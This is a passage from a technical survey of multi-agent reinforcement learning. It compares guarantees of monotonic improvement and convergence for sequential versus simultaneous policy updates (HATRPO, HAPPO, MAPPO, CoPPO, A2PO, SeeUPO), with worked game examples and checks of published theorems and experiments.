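- every order of the agents has a positive probability at each stage.

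The proof also assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and agents that see the full state.

The return never falls and has an upper limit, so it must converge. Suppose that some agent could still raise its own term at a limit point. That agent has a positive probability of going first at every stage, so the expected return would keep rising by more than some fixed amount. This contradicts convergence, so no agent can raise its own term at a limit point.

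The KL penalty alone can't hold the agents in place, because near the current policy the expected advantage changes in proportion to the size of the step, whereas the penalty grows with its square. If A raises its lifting probability in the crate game by a small amount d, the gain is 7.04d and the penalty is about 122d², so the gain exceeds the penalty for any step below about 0.057. In general, an agent with a better policy available can always gain by moving a little way towards it. If no agent can gain from any step, each is therefore already playing a best response to the others. The floor η limits this to the best response among policies that keep every action possible.

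A Nash equilibrium can be far from the best joint policy. Bertsekas gives an example that translates into rewards as follows:

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | −1 | −2 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | −2 | 0 |

The team does best when both agents choose 1. But if both choose 0, either agent would lower the return by switching alone. An agent prefers 1 only if its partner chooses 1 more than a third of the time. If both agents start below a third, the first to update lowers its probability of choosing 1, and the second then does the same. The return improves at every stage as the team settles on the worse equilibrium.

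The shortfall from the best return can be arbitrarily large. If the reward for both agents choosing 1 is raised from 0 to 97, both choosing 0 is still an equilibrium worth −1. The threshold falls from a third to 1%, so fewer starting points lead to that equilibrium, but a team that starts below the threshold still ends up 98 short of the best return. A guarantee that the return never falls does not rule out this outcome, because leaving the equilibrium would require both agents to change at once or one of them to accept a temporary loss.

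### A shared objective rather than a shared reward

The decomposition lemma is only arithmetic and would hold for any agent's reward. The agents need a common goal so that the terms add up to the change in a single quantity they are all trying to raise.

That quantity can also be a measure of group welfare that combines the agents' separate rewards. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) use such a measure in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where all agents maximise it. A parameter α sets how much the measure favours agents with low returns. At α = 0, the measure is the sum of the agents' returns, and as α grows, it increasingly reflects the return of the worst-off agent.

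Xu and colleagues replace the joint advantage with a weighted sum of the agents' own advantages. Each weight is roughly 1 divided by that agent's expected return raised to the power α. If α is 1 and two agents expect returns of 1 and 4, an advantage for the first counts four times as much as one for the second. The decomposition, the bound and the sequential algorithm carry over with a different constant. The welfare measure improves monotonically, but an individual agent's return can still fall.

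### When agents share parameters

The guarantee assumes that each agent has its own policy. If all agents share one neural network, updating one agent's policy also changes the others'.

Sharing can also rule out good joint policies altogether. Kuba and colleagues show this with an even number of agents, n, that each choose 0 or 1. The team receives 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and nothing otherwise. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time. If all agents must choose 0 with the same probability θ, the expected reward is

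J(θ) = 2 · θ^(n/2) · (1 − θ)^(n/2)

This is highest at θ = ½, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. Two agents therefore earn half the optimum, and ten agents earn about 0.2% of it.

The result applies to a shared policy that does not distinguish between agents. Adding each agent's identity to its observation removes the restriction in this game, but Zhong and colleagues note that agents with different roles can still interfere with one another's learning through the shared network.

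Separate policies allow the team to reach the optimum, but the convergence theorem does not guarantee that it will. If every agent chooses at random, neither action is better for any one of them, so the team is at a Nash equilibrium. Its return is 2/2ⁿ, the best a shared policy could achieve. With exact advantages, the sequential algorithm would stay there, although in practice sampling noise would probably push the agents away.

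### Mirror learning

HATRPO and HAPPO drop the penalty that the original proof relies on. Zhong and colleagues address this with a more general framework, heterogeneous-agent mirror learning. An algorithm in this framework has three components:

- A **drift functional** is a penalty for changing an agent's policy. It is never negative, and it is zero and flat at the old policy, so very small steps cost almost nothing.
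- A **neighbourhood operator** sets which new policies an agent may choose. It must include every policy within some small distance of the old one.
- A **sampling distribution** sets how much weight each state receives. Every state must have some weight, and the weights must change smoothly with the joint policy.

The agents update one at a time in a random order, and each maximises its expected advantage, given the updates before it, minus a drift penalty. Zhong and colleagues prove that any such algorithm improves monotonically and that its returns converge to the return of a Nash equilibrium.

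The proof of improvement is closer to Bertsekas's argument than to the trust-region bound. If every agent's objective is at least zero in every state, the new joint policy is at least as good from every starting state. Changes in how often the team visits each state then can't cause a loss, so the proof doesn't need the large constant C.

HATRPO fits the framework with no drift and a neighbourhood defined by its KL limit. In HAPPO, the drift is the amount that clipping removes from the objective. It is never negative, and it is zero near the old policy, where clipping has no effect. The theorem therefore applies even if clipping doesn't act as a true trust region. With no drift and no limit on the new policy, the framework gives agent-by-agent policy iteration in a random order. Zhong and colleagues also use it to derive sequential versions of other standard algorithms, including HADDPG and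 HATD3, which learn from stored experience.

These results still require exact advantages and an exact solution to each agent's maximisation problem. The practical algorithms instead take a few gradient steps on sampled data. They also use neural networks, which usually cannot change an agent's behaviour in one state without changing it in other states, so a step that improves average performance may still reduce performance in some states.

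## Can simultaneous updates guarantee improvement too?

Simultaneous updates can guarantee improvement if the agents' combined policy change is small enough, although the literature appears to disagree. Kuba and colleagues write that MAPPO-style training, in which every agent stays inside its own trust region, "cannot offer a rigorous guarantee of monotonic improvement during training". Sun and colleagues derive a guarantee for the same kind of training by limiting the sum of all the agents' policy changes.

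The two claims are compatible. Kuba and colleagues rely on the a1·a2 game, which shows that a limit on each agent is not enough by itself, but a KL limit less than a quarter as large would have prevented the loss. It is harder to prove how tight the limit must be in general. Sun and colleagues' theorem is too weak to do this in realistic settings, but a different bound works.

### Joint and independent ratios

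Suppose both robots in the crate game raise their probability of lifting from 0.5 to 0.6. Each robot's probability ratio is then 1.2 for lifting and 0.8 for waiting. These are called independent ratios because each measures a single agent's change. The joint ratio is the product of the two robots' ratios and measures how much the probability of their joint action has changed. It is 1.44 if both robots lift, 0.96 if only one does and 0.64 if both wait.

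A team that uses joint ratios optimises its joint policy as a single learner would, so the single-agent trust-region theorem applies. The PPO version clips the product of the ratios. With a clipping range of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding the robots for lifting together more often once each lifts with probability 0.548. Independent clipping raises this threshold to 0.6. The difference grows with team size. If ten agents each reach a ratio of 1.2, the joint ratio is 6.2.

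MAPPO uses independent ratios. So does independent PPO (IPPO), which replaces MAPPO's centralised critic with one that sees only an agent's local information.

### A limit on the total change

Sun and colleagues bound the change in return from the point of view of any one agent, k. Let αⱼ be the total variation between agent j's old and new policies, averaged over the states that agent k visits. Let S be the sum of these changes over all N agents, and M the largest absolute advantage. Their Theorem 3.7 is

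J(new) − J(old) ≥ [ U₁ + … + U_N − 2NγMS / (1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ)

Uⱼ is the surrogate gain from agent j's update. It equals the average of (rⱼ − 1) times an advantage, where rⱼ is agent j's independent ratio. The proof swaps in the new policies one at a time, as in the breakdown of the state transition shift, and then bounds how much the distribution of visited states can change.

The penalty depends on the total change, so each agent must change less as the team grows. Sun and colleagues propose a limit of δ/N per agent, where δ is the limit for the team. They also show that if an agent's ratios stay between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, its total variation is at most ε. With δ = 0.5, ε can be 0.1 for five agents, 0.05 for ten and about 0.02 for 27.

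The theorem is hard to apply directly because the advantage in Uⱼ is defined with some agents already following their new policies. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that practical algorithms cannot collect samples for every such mixture of old and new policies, so they use one batch and accept a biased estimate.

### Tests in StarCraft

Sun and colleagues tested these ideas in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit. They first found that clipping alone did not keep the ratios within the limits the δ/N rule assumes. In a five-agent battle, some ratios passed 1.2 with clipping at 0.1, where the assumed limit is 1.1, and some reached 1.6 with clipping at 0.3, where the limit is 1.3. The range of ratios widened as the algorithm made more passes over the same batch.

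Clipping reduced the size of the updates. With a range of 0.1, each agent's average total variation stayed below 0.2, whereas without clipping the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.8. When Sun and colleagues kept the range at 0.1 and changed the number of agents, the total divergence grew almost in proportion to team size.

Smaller updates also led to better results. In one comparison, clipping at 0.1 gave the highest returns on all four maps. Training with clipping at 0.5 or 1.0 soon stalled, especially with ten or 27 agents. For teams of those sizes, Sun and colleagues recommend values such as 0.08, 0.05 or 0.03. A value of 0.01 was too small for teams of five and eight to improve effectively.

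They then applied the same clipping values to joint and independent ratios in the ten-agent and 27-agent battles. Joint clipping did better at a value of 0.1, and its lead was larger at 0.5. However, the same value limits a product of 27 ratios much more strictly than it limits each ratio separately, so the test partly compares small updates with large ones. The results support limiting the total change, but they do not show that Theorem 3.7 gives the right limit.

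### CoPPO

*Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2021) uses joint ratios with simultaneous updates. In its algorithm, CoPPO, all agents start from the same old policies and data and switch to their new policies together. While computing its new policy, each agent multiplies its own advantage by the product of the other agents' current ratios. This gives CoPPO agents information about one another's updates that MAPPO agents lack.

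As in HAPPO, the product of ratios can be very noisy. Wu and colleagues prove that its variance is at least the product of the individual variances, and conclude that it grows exponentially with the number of agents. The inequality alone does not prove this, because a product of variances below 1 shrinks as agents are added. But the variance does grow exponentially when the agents act independently. If each ratio has variance v, the product of m ratios has variance (1 + v)ᵐ − 1. For example, if each ratio is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8, v is 0.04 and the product of ten ratios has variance 0.48.

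Clipping the whole product also means that agents that change quickly can push it to the shared limit before another agent has changed. CoPPO therefore clips the product of the other agents' ratios to within 0.1 of 1, multiplies it by the agent's own ratio, and clips the result to within 0.2 of 1. An agent can then always raise its own ratio to at least 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09, before reaching the outer limit. If the inner range were zero, the other agents' updates would have no effect and the objective would use independent ratios, as MAPPO's does.

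Wu and colleagues tested CoPPO on a game in which four agents each choose one of nine actions. The team receives 50 if all four match, −50 if exactly three match and −40 otherwise. CoPPO earned a higher average reward over 100 runs than MAPPO and two other methods. It worked best with an intermediate inner clipping range. In StarCraft, they describe it as competitive with MAPPO.

### One bound for both update orders

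Wang and colleagues compare how far each algorithm's surrogate objective can be from the true return. CoPPO updates agents simultaneously and HAPPO updates them in turn, but both have the same bound for the joint policy. This is because both use the joint surrogate, whose error depends only on the old and new joint policies.

Update order still affects whether an algorithm can find a joint policy with a positive surrogate gain. In the idealised version of HAPPO, each agent can keep its own term from being negative by leaving its policy unchanged. CoPPO instead uses approximations to split the joint objective into a separate objective for each agent, so Wu and colleagues describe its improvement as approximately monotonic.

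The table shows the formulas from Wang and colleagues evaluated for ten agents with γ = 0.9. Values are in units of M, the largest absolute joint advantage. The last row gives the largest gain the surrogate could predict.

| Method | Penalty if each agent's total variation is 0.01 | Penalty if it is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| CoPPO and HAPPO | 1.9 | 0.033 |
| A2PO, not counting any error left by its correction for stale data | 1.2 | 0.019 |
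| PPO in turn, with fresh rollouts for each agent | 0.33 | 0.0036 |
| Largest possible predicted gain | 2.0 | 0.20 |

### Linear and quadratic penalties

When every agent's policy change is ten times smaller, the largest possible gain and MAPPO's penalty both fall to a tenth, but the penalty for CoPPO and HAPPO falls to less than a fiftieth. This is because MAPPO's penalty is linear in the policy change, while the penalty for CoPPO and HAPPO is quadratic when the change is small.

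Whether the bound can guarantee improvement depends on how the penalty scales with step size. In the sequential case, the penalty is quadratic, so it shrinks faster than the gain as steps get smaller, and an agent with a better policy available can always improve by taking a small enough step. A linear penalty shrinks at the same rate as the gain, so smaller steps may never make the gain exceed the penalty.

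MAPPO's listed penalty is 4MS/(1 − γ), and its surrogate gain is at most 2MS/(1 − γ). The penalty is at least twice the gain, so the bound cannot guarantee improvement for any update. In the theorem from Sun and colleagues, the surrogate terms sum to at most 2MS, and the penalty inside the brackets is 2NγMS/(1 − γ). The theorem can therefore guarantee improvement only if γ is below 1/(N + 1), which is one third for two agents and one eleventh for ten, but training commonly uses a γ of about 0.99.

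In both cases, the linear penalty comes from a loose step in the proof. Wang and colleagues bound the true gain and MAPPO's predicted gain separately and add the bounds, even though the two gains mostly cancel when the policy change is small. Sun and colleagues multiply the change in visited states by M, but they could have used a quantity that also shrinks with the policy change. Theorem 1 in CoPPO's paper also gives a linear bound, but Wu and colleagues reach a quadratic bound one line earlier in the proof and then loosen it.

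### Expanding the product of ratios

The following derivation, which is not in any of these papers, shows that independent ratios do not require a linear penalty. It assumes that the agents know the exact joint advantages, A.

Write each agent's ratio as rᵢ = 1 + xᵢ, so that xᵢ is the relative change in the probability of its action. For two agents,

r₁r₂ − 1 = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

The joint surrogate gain is the average, over actions from the old policies, of the left-hand side times A. The independent surrogate gain is the same average of (x₁ + x₂) times A. They differ by the average of x₁x₂A, which is another form of the cross term from the product game.

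The average size of xᵢ is 2αᵢ, where αᵢ is now agent i's largest total variation in any state. The agents choose their actions independently, so the average size of x₁x₂ is at most 4α₁α₂. The gap in each state is therefore at most 4Mα₁α₂, which is second order. In the crate game, the numbers are:

| Increase in each robot's lifting probability | Independent surrogate gain | Joint surrogate gain | Gap | True gain |
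|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.408 | 1.613 | 0.205 | 1.482 |
| 0.05 | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.051 | 0.725 |
| 0.025 | 0.352 | 0.365 | 0.013 | 0.357 |

Halving the step cuts the gap to a quarter. Adding the gap to the usual penalty for the joint surrogate gives

J(new) ≥ J(old) + G₁ + G₂ − 4Mα₁α₂/(1 − γ) − 4γM(α₁ + α₂)²/(1 − γ)²

G₁ and G₂ are the surrogate's predicted gains for each agent if the other keeps its old policy. Both penalties are quadratic, so simultaneous updates with independent ratios have an improvement guarantee.

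In a game from Zhong and colleagues, two agents earn most by choosing differently. If each agent raises its probability of choosing 1 by d, the independent surrogate predicts a gain of d. M is 1.75, and γ can be 0 because the game lasts one step. MAPPO's listed penalty is then 14d, which exceeds the predicted gain for any positive d. But the quadratic bound guarantees a gain of at least d − 7d², which is positive for d below about 0.14. The actual gain is positive for d below 0.2.

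Agents can also apply this guarantee without knowing one another's updates. Since 4α₁α₂ is at most 2α₁² + 2α₂², each agent can subtract a penalty based only on its own change. In terms of KL divergence, each agent maximises

Gᵢ − [C + M/(1 − γ)] · KLᵢ

where C is the constant from the sequential guarantee. Keeping the old policy again scores zero, so the team's return cannot fall.

In the crate game, C is 60.8 and the extra term is 15.2. Both robots move at once from 0.5 to about 0.523, which guarantees a return of at least 2.56 and gives a true return of 2.73. When they updated in turn, the guaranteed return was 2.62 and the true return was 2.83. Both returns are higher with turns because the second robot uses the actual cross term, whereas a simultaneous update must allow for the worst case.

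For larger teams, the expansion also has terms for groups of three or more agents, but these shrink even faster. If the total variation summed over all agents is at most one half, the gap is at most 3MS²/(1 − γ). With ten agents and γ = 0.99, allowing for this gap adds less than 4% to the penalty in the sequential guarantee. Most of that penalty accounts for changes in the states the team visits, which occur under either update order. As in the sequential case, the guarantee permits only very small steps when γ is close to 1.

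### Dividing one limit among the agents

A limit on the team's total change must still be divided among the agents. The simplest way is to divide it equally, as the δ/N rule does. Sun and colleagues note that MATRPO, an earlier multi-agent version of TRPO by Li and He, also divides the trust region by the number of agents, though in a setting with private rewards. They suggest that equal shares may explain why independent clipping did worse than joint clipping in their tests, and they leave the best division as an open question.

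For very small steps, an agent's gain is proportional to the size of its step, while its KL divergence is proportional to the square of that size. The total gain is therefore highest when each agent's share of the KL limit is proportional to the square of its gain per unit of step. If one of two agents gains three times as much per unit as the other, it should receive 90% of the limit. This gives a total gain about 12% higher than equal shares would.

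Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, replace HATRPO's equal limits with one KL budget for the whole team. Their agents update in turn, but simultaneous updates raise the same problem of how to divide a budget. They propose two methods:

- HATRPO-G tries an update for every remaining agent, using whatever is left of the budget. It accepts the update with the highest predicted gain per unit of KL divergence, subtracts its cost and repeats.
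- HATRPO-W calculates the shares in advance. It gives each agent a score U and sets its limit to U/λ − 1, or to zero if that is negative, choosing λ so that the limits add up to the budget.

The published formula for HATRPO-W defines U as the agent's average advantage under its existing policy, but exact advantages average to zero under the policy they are measured against. Every agent would then receive a limit of zero. In the experiments, HATRPO-W gave larger limits to agents with higher estimated advantages, so the formula does not fully explain how the method worked.

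Shek and colleagues compared both methods with HATRPO under the same total budget. In one two-agent game, the policies start near a minor peak in the reward. HATRPO stayed near it, while both new methods let one agent take larger steps and reached a higher peak further away. Across their experiments, which also included simulated robots in which separate agents controlled different body parts, HATRPO-G improved final performance by 25.2% and HATRPO-W by 22.5%. The standard deviation of HATRPO-G's results was 39% higher than that of HATRPO-W's. Both methods also change which agents update first, so the larger limits may not explain all of the improvement.

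## Does it matter which agent updates first?

Two agents each choose A or B. The team receives 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. Agent 1 currently plays A and agent 2 plays B. Each agent updates by switching to its exact best reply to the other's current choice.

| Who updates | What happens | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 first | Agent 1 switches to B, and agent 2 then stays at B | 1 |
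| Agent 2 first | Agent 2 switches to A, and agent 1 then stays at A | 2 |
| Both together | The agents swap actions, then swap back, without end | 0 |

Update order can therefore affect whether learning converges, how long it takes, and which equilibrium the agents reach. The guarantee of monotonic improvement holds whichever agent updates first, so it gives no reason to expect the outcome worth 2 rather than the one worth 1.

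Order matters so much here because each agent changes its policy completely in one update. If the agents instead adjust their probabilities of choosing A by small gradient steps, agent 2's gradient towards A is initially twice as large as agent 1's gradient towards B, because matching on A gives twice the return. Agent 2 shifts to A before agent 1 has moved far from it, and the team reaches a return of 2 whichever agent updates first, and also when both update at once.

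### Convergence and speed

When agents share a reward and take turns making exact best replies, every change of action raises the return. They can never go back to a joint action they have left, so with a finite number of actions they must stop at an equilibrium. This convergence holds for any update order in which every agent keeps getting turns, and it also holds in potential games.

When agents have no shared goal and the game has no potential function, update order can determine whether learning converges. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) studies games in which every player's payoffs are independent random numbers. Players take turns making best replies, either in a fixed cycle or with the next player drawn at random. About 63% of large random games have a pure Nash equilibrium, in which every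 player chooses a single action with certainty. In large games with more than two players, the fixed cycle almost never reaches a pure equilibrium, while the random order reaches one in almost every game that has one.

The difference arises because players can get stuck in a loop under a fixed order. Best replies are deterministic, so if players updating in a fixed cycle return to the same joint action with the same player to move, they will repeat their path forever. They might be able to leave the loop if a particular player moved at a particular point, but the fixed cycle never gives that player the turn there, while a random order eventually does.

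Heinrich and colleagues prove that the fixed cycle's chance of success shrinks roughly as 1/√q, where q is the smallest number of combinations of other players' actions that any player can face. If everyone has two actions, each additional player doubles q. Amiet and colleagues' proof for the random order covers only games with two actions per player. With more actions, the evidence comes from simulations, in which the success rate settled near 63% even in fairly small games.

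With two players, both orders succeed equally often. A random draw sometimes gives the same player two turns in a row, and the second turn changes nothing, so the players follow the same path as when they alternate but take about twice as long.

Randomness also slows convergence in larger games. Heinrich and colleagues simulated three-player games using repeating sequences with varying amounts of randomness. The more random sequences reached equilibrium more often but took more steps when they succeeded. For potential games, which have no loops to escape, they cite Durand and Gaujal's result that a fixed cycle is the fastest order on average. A cooperative team making exact best replies therefore does not need a random order to converge, and may converge faster without one.

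### Why HATRPO shuffles its agents

The convergence theorem for HATRPO's idealised algorithm assumes that agents update in a random order, because the proof by Kuba and colleagues relies on every agent having some chance of going first. The first agent compares its options while all the others still have their old policies, but later agents compare theirs against a partly updated team. A later agent that finds nothing to gain may therefore not be playing a best response to the others' old policies.

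The idealised algorithm would also converge with a fixed order, by an argument that is not in the paper. Suppose agent 1 always goes first. At a limit point, it cannot raise its own term, and the KL penalty makes every other policy strictly worse than its current one. Its steps must therefore shrink to zero as the joint policy approaches that point. Agent 2 then faces a team that has barely changed, almost as if it had gone first, and the same argument applies to each later agent in turn. The argument requires γ > 0, because otherwise no penalty breaks ties.

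Kuba and colleagues tested a fixed order on two simulated robots, one controlled by two agents and the other by six. It lowered HATRPO's final performance, especially with six agents, although HATRPO still beat MAPPO. They take this as support for their theory. But if the exact algorithm converges either way, the drop may come from noise in the practical version. Under a fixed order, the same agent always updates last, using advantages that carry the noise of every other agent's probability ratio. Shuffling changes which agent is last. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

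### Putting the agent with most to gain first

A2PO chooses its update order partly by how much each agent's actions matter. Wang and colleagues treat a stage as block coordinate ascent, a standard method that maximises a function by changing one group of variables (here, one agent's policy) while holding the rest fixed. A well-known rule for such problems is to change the group with the steepest gradient first. Similarly, the greedy version of A2PO prioritises the agent whose advantages have the largest average absolute value. Absolute values are necessary because the advantages average to zero.

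In the A/B game, suppose agent 1 chooses A 90% of the time and agent 2 chooses it 10% of the time. The average size of the advantages is 0.13 for agent 1 and 0.31 for agent 2, so the greedy rule updates agent 2 first. If each agent then switches to its exact best reply in turn, they reach the better equilibrium.

However, the score averages over the actions an agent currently takes, so an agent that almost never tries a much better action still gets a score close to zero.

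Choosing the largest immediate gain can also lead a team to a worse equilibrium, as in this game:

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 1 | 0 | 10 |

If both agents start at 0, agent 2 can gain 2 and agent 1 can gain only 1. But the team stops at 2 if agent 2 goes first, and earns 10 if agent 1 goes first, because agent 2 then replies with its third action.

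Wang and colleagues add randomness because a purely greedy order may converge too early. Their semi-greedy rule alternates between drawing an agent at random and picking the remaining agent with the largest score. As written, the rule starts with a random pick, so any agent can go first in a stage. In practice they rank the agents once per stage, which avoids recalculating every remaining agent's advantages after each update.

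Wang and colleagues compared the semi-greedy rule with cyclic, random and purely greedy orders, and the semi-greedy rule performed best on every task in their main comparison. The choice of order mattered less when the agents were similar or had symmetrical roles. On one StarCraft map, a unit that often had the smallest advantages under the cyclic and random orders had advantages level with its teammates' under the greedy order. They leave a theory of these selection rules to future work.

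A2PO also limits early agents more tightly than late ones. The agent in position k of n has the clipping range

ε · (0.5 + 0.5 · k/n)

With ten agents and ε = 0.2, the clipping range is 0.11 for the first agent and 0.20 for the last. Every later agent in the stage learns from rollouts that predate the first agent's change, so an early change causes more non-stationarity than a late one. A2PO also clips the product of the agents' ratios, so large early changes can leave later agents little room to change their policies.

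The clipping rule partly counteracts the selection rule. Greedy selection updates agents with large advantages earlier, when clipping limits them to small steps. The methods that Shek and colleagues proposed for dividing a KL budget instead give such agents larger limits. Wang and colleagues still found that adaptive clipping improved A2PO's results, again mainly when the agents differed from one another.

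### Updating in batches

Updating agents one at a time is slow in large teams, so Wang and colleagues divide the agents into blocks and update all the agents in a block together. Ten agents might form blocks of three, three and four, which reduces ten updates to three. Even so, training a simulated humanoid with 17 agents took A2PO about 19 hours, compared with 12 for MAPPO. The gap was smaller in a StarCraft battle with 27 agents, at about 16 hours against 13. A2PO's updates took about 3.6 times as long as MAPPO's for the humanoid and 1.6 times as long for the StarCraft battle.

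*B2MAPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts agents into batches according to which agents depend on one another. Independent agents update together, and dependent agents update in sequence. MAPPO is the special case with one batch, and HAPPO and A2PO are the case with one batch per agent. This can work because when the cross term from the product game is zero for two agents, neither update needs to account for the other, and updating them in sequence would only waste time.

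The groups are hard to find. Dividing the agents into the fewest possible batches is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large team, and the dependencies between agents are usually unknown. B2MAPO trains a separate network to estimate these dependencies and arranges the agents in a graph without loops. Agents that depend on no one can go into the first batch, agents that depend only on the first batch can go into the second, and so on.

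Zhang and colleagues prove an improvement bound like A2PO's, but theirs treats each batch of agents as a single learner. If the network wrongly puts two dependent agents in the same batch, each computes its update without accounting for the other's, and the updates can interfere as they would in MAPPO.

Zhang and colleagues report that B2MAPO performs better than A2PO in StarCraft and simulated football, with 60.4% less training time and 78.7% less execution time. The faster execution comes from a second set of policies, the only ones that act after training. B2MAPO trains them with MAPPO alongside the first set and periodically moves them closer to it. Batching cannot explain the faster execution, because update order has no effect on agents that have finished training.

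### Updating a dialogue from its last turn

A random order gives every agent a chance to go first, but updating from last to first makes sense when agents act one after another and can see what came before. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a single language model working on a task over several turns, for example by calling functions in other software. It treats each turn as a separate agent whose action is the model's whole response and whose policy depends on the task and the earlier responses. All the turns share the final reward. SeeUPO updates the last turn first and works back to the first.

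This follows the logic of backward induction, the standard way to solve sequential games. The best final response depends only on what has already happened in the dialogue. Changes to the policies for earlier turns affect how often each situation arises, but not which response is best in it. The policy for the last turn can therefore converge first. The policy for the turn before it can then learn the value of each option given the best continuation, and so on back to the first turn.

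Suppose the A/B game is now a dialogue in which turn 1 chooses A or B and turn 2 sees the choice before replying. At first, turn 1 chooses B and turn 2 always replies with B, for a return of 1. If turn 2 updates first, it learns to match either choice. Turn 1 then switches to A, and the return reaches 2 in one stage. If turn 1 updates first, it stays at B, because choosing A would still earn 0. Turn 2 then learns to match, but turn 1 cannot switch to A until the next stage.

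Both orders reach the best outcome in this example. They also do so in general if updates are exact and unrestricted in every possible situation. For a dialogue of T turns, the reverse order then needs one stage. The forward order needs at most T, because each stage makes at least one more turn optimal, counting back from the end.

Hu and colleagues prove that the reverse order converges to the globally optimal policy. This is a stronger result than HATRPO's convergence to a Nash equilibrium, and it depends on several assumptions:

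- Each turn can observe everything relevant that happened earlier. The formal model includes only the task and previous responses, which is enough if the same function calls always return the same results.
- The advantages are accurate even for situations the model rarely reaches. If turn 1 never tries A, turn 2 gets no experience of replying to it.
- Later turns are already optimal when an earlier turn updates. A clipped update moves only part of the way, so in practice this can hold only after many stages.
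- Each turn has its own policy. In the experiments all turns share the same weights, so updating turn 1 also changes how the model behaves in the last turn.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge the last point and argue that a large model has enough capacity to behave differently in different turns. Their argument is plausible, but the proof does not cover it.

The experiments used two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5, and two benchmarks: AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, which tests function calling. Averaged over both benchmarks, Qwen3 completed 60.8% of attempts when trained with SeeUPO and 42.4% with GRPO, the best of the three alternatives. GRPO is a relative of PPO that replaces the critic by comparing several attempts at the same task. Qwen2.5 completed 53.1% with SeeUPO and 42.8% with PPO, the best alternative for that model. SeeUPO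 took about 1.5 times as long per training step.

These comparisons change more than the update order, but Hu and colleagues also varied the order alone with Qwen3:

| Update order | AppWorld, attempts completed | BFCL v4, attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn to first | 63.6% | 58.0% |
| First turn to last | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| Random | 33.3% | 51.3% |

The reverse order did best, as the theory predicts. Hu and colleagues attribute the random order's poor result to its disruption of backward induction, but this does not explain why it did worse than the forward order. A random order updates any given later turn before an earlier one about half the time, whereas the forward order never does, so the random order should have come second. Interference through the shared weights may explain the result, or it may be chance, since the published comparison gives a single figure for each order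 and no measure of variation between training runs. Normalising the advantages had a similarly large effect. With the reverse order, leaving them unscaled instead of normalising them across each batch cut the AppWorld score from 63.6% to 39.9%.

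## Do the guarantees hold in practice?

Practical methods differ in many details from the versions analysed in their theorems, including how the code scales the advantages. The proofs behind HATRPO and HAPPO cover idealised versions of those algorithms, so only experiments can show whether updating agents one at a time helps in practice. Most published experiments change several things at once, which makes the effect of update order hard to isolate.

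### From theorem to code

| The theorem assumes | HATRPO uses | HAPPO uses |
|---|---|---|
| The largest KL divergence at any state | The average over visited states | No KL divergence |
| A penalty of C times that divergence | A fixed limit | Clipped probability ratios |
| Exact joint advantages | Estimates from a learned critic | Estimates from a learned critic |
| The best policy for each agent's objective | One approximate step, shortened if necessary | Several gradient passes over the batch |
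| Agents that see the full state | Often only each agent's observations | Often only each agent's observations |

Kuba and colleagues replace the largest KL divergence with the average because finding the largest would mean checking every state at every iteration. But the average can be small even when the policy changes a lot in some states. For example, if a policy changes in only one of 1,000 equally common states, with a KL divergence of 5 there, the average is 0.005, which satisfies a typical limit of 0.01.

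HAPPO's clipping is looser still, since ratios can drift outside the clipping range, as Sun and colleagues measured.

In the proof, an agent that keeps its old policy scores zero, so any positive score is a real improvement. This no longer holds when advantages are estimated, because a positive score may just be an estimation error, which the theorem doesn't account for. If γ is 0.99, each estimate is off by up to 0.1, and the total variation distance between the old and new policies is 0.05, the predicted gain can be wrong by 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.

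The simplification in the last row of the table is deliberate. Zhong and colleagues assume full observation in their proofs because solving the problem exactly under partial observation can take more than exponential time. In their code, agents act on their own observations, sometimes with a recurrent network that retains information from earlier ones.

### The size of C

The penalty constant C is 4γ · max|A| / (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and max|A| = 1, C is 39,600, so an update with a KL divergence of 0.01 has a penalty of 396.

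The penalty is about 28 times the largest possible gain from such an update. A KL divergence of 0.01 limits the total variation to at most √(0.01/2), or about 0.071. The expected advantage in any state can then rise by at most 0.14, or at most 14 in total over all future steps.

Comparing the two formulas shows that the bound cannot guarantee that an update improves performance if its KL divergence is above (1 − γ)² / (8γ²), which is about 0.000013 when γ is 0.99. This limit does not depend on the size of the rewards, which scales the gain and the penalty equally.

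In practice, Le and Ta set the average KL limit for their version of HATRPO to 0.001, 0.005 and 0.12 on three StarCraft maps, all with γ = 0.99. These limits are roughly 80 to 9,400 times the ceiling. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the updates to help, though exceeding the ceiling does not mean that they do harm.

The mirror-learning theorem from Zhong and colleagues doesn't use C, so large steps alone don't violate its conditions. Its proof instead assumes that each agent can restore its old policy in any single state where the new one would be worse. An agent that stores separate probabilities for every state can do this, but one that uses a neural network generally cannot.

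### The variance of multiplied ratios

In HATRPO and HAPPO, the last agent in a team of 27 weights its data by the product of the 26 earlier agents' ratios. That product is about 114 if each ratio is 1.2 and about 0.003 if each is 0.8. A few samples with very large weights can therefore dominate the update.

Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8. The weights then average 1 and have a variance of 1.77. A standard rule of thumb divides the sample size by one plus this variance. By that estimate, the last agent learns as if it had only 36% of the batch. If the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, the share falls to about 0.3%.

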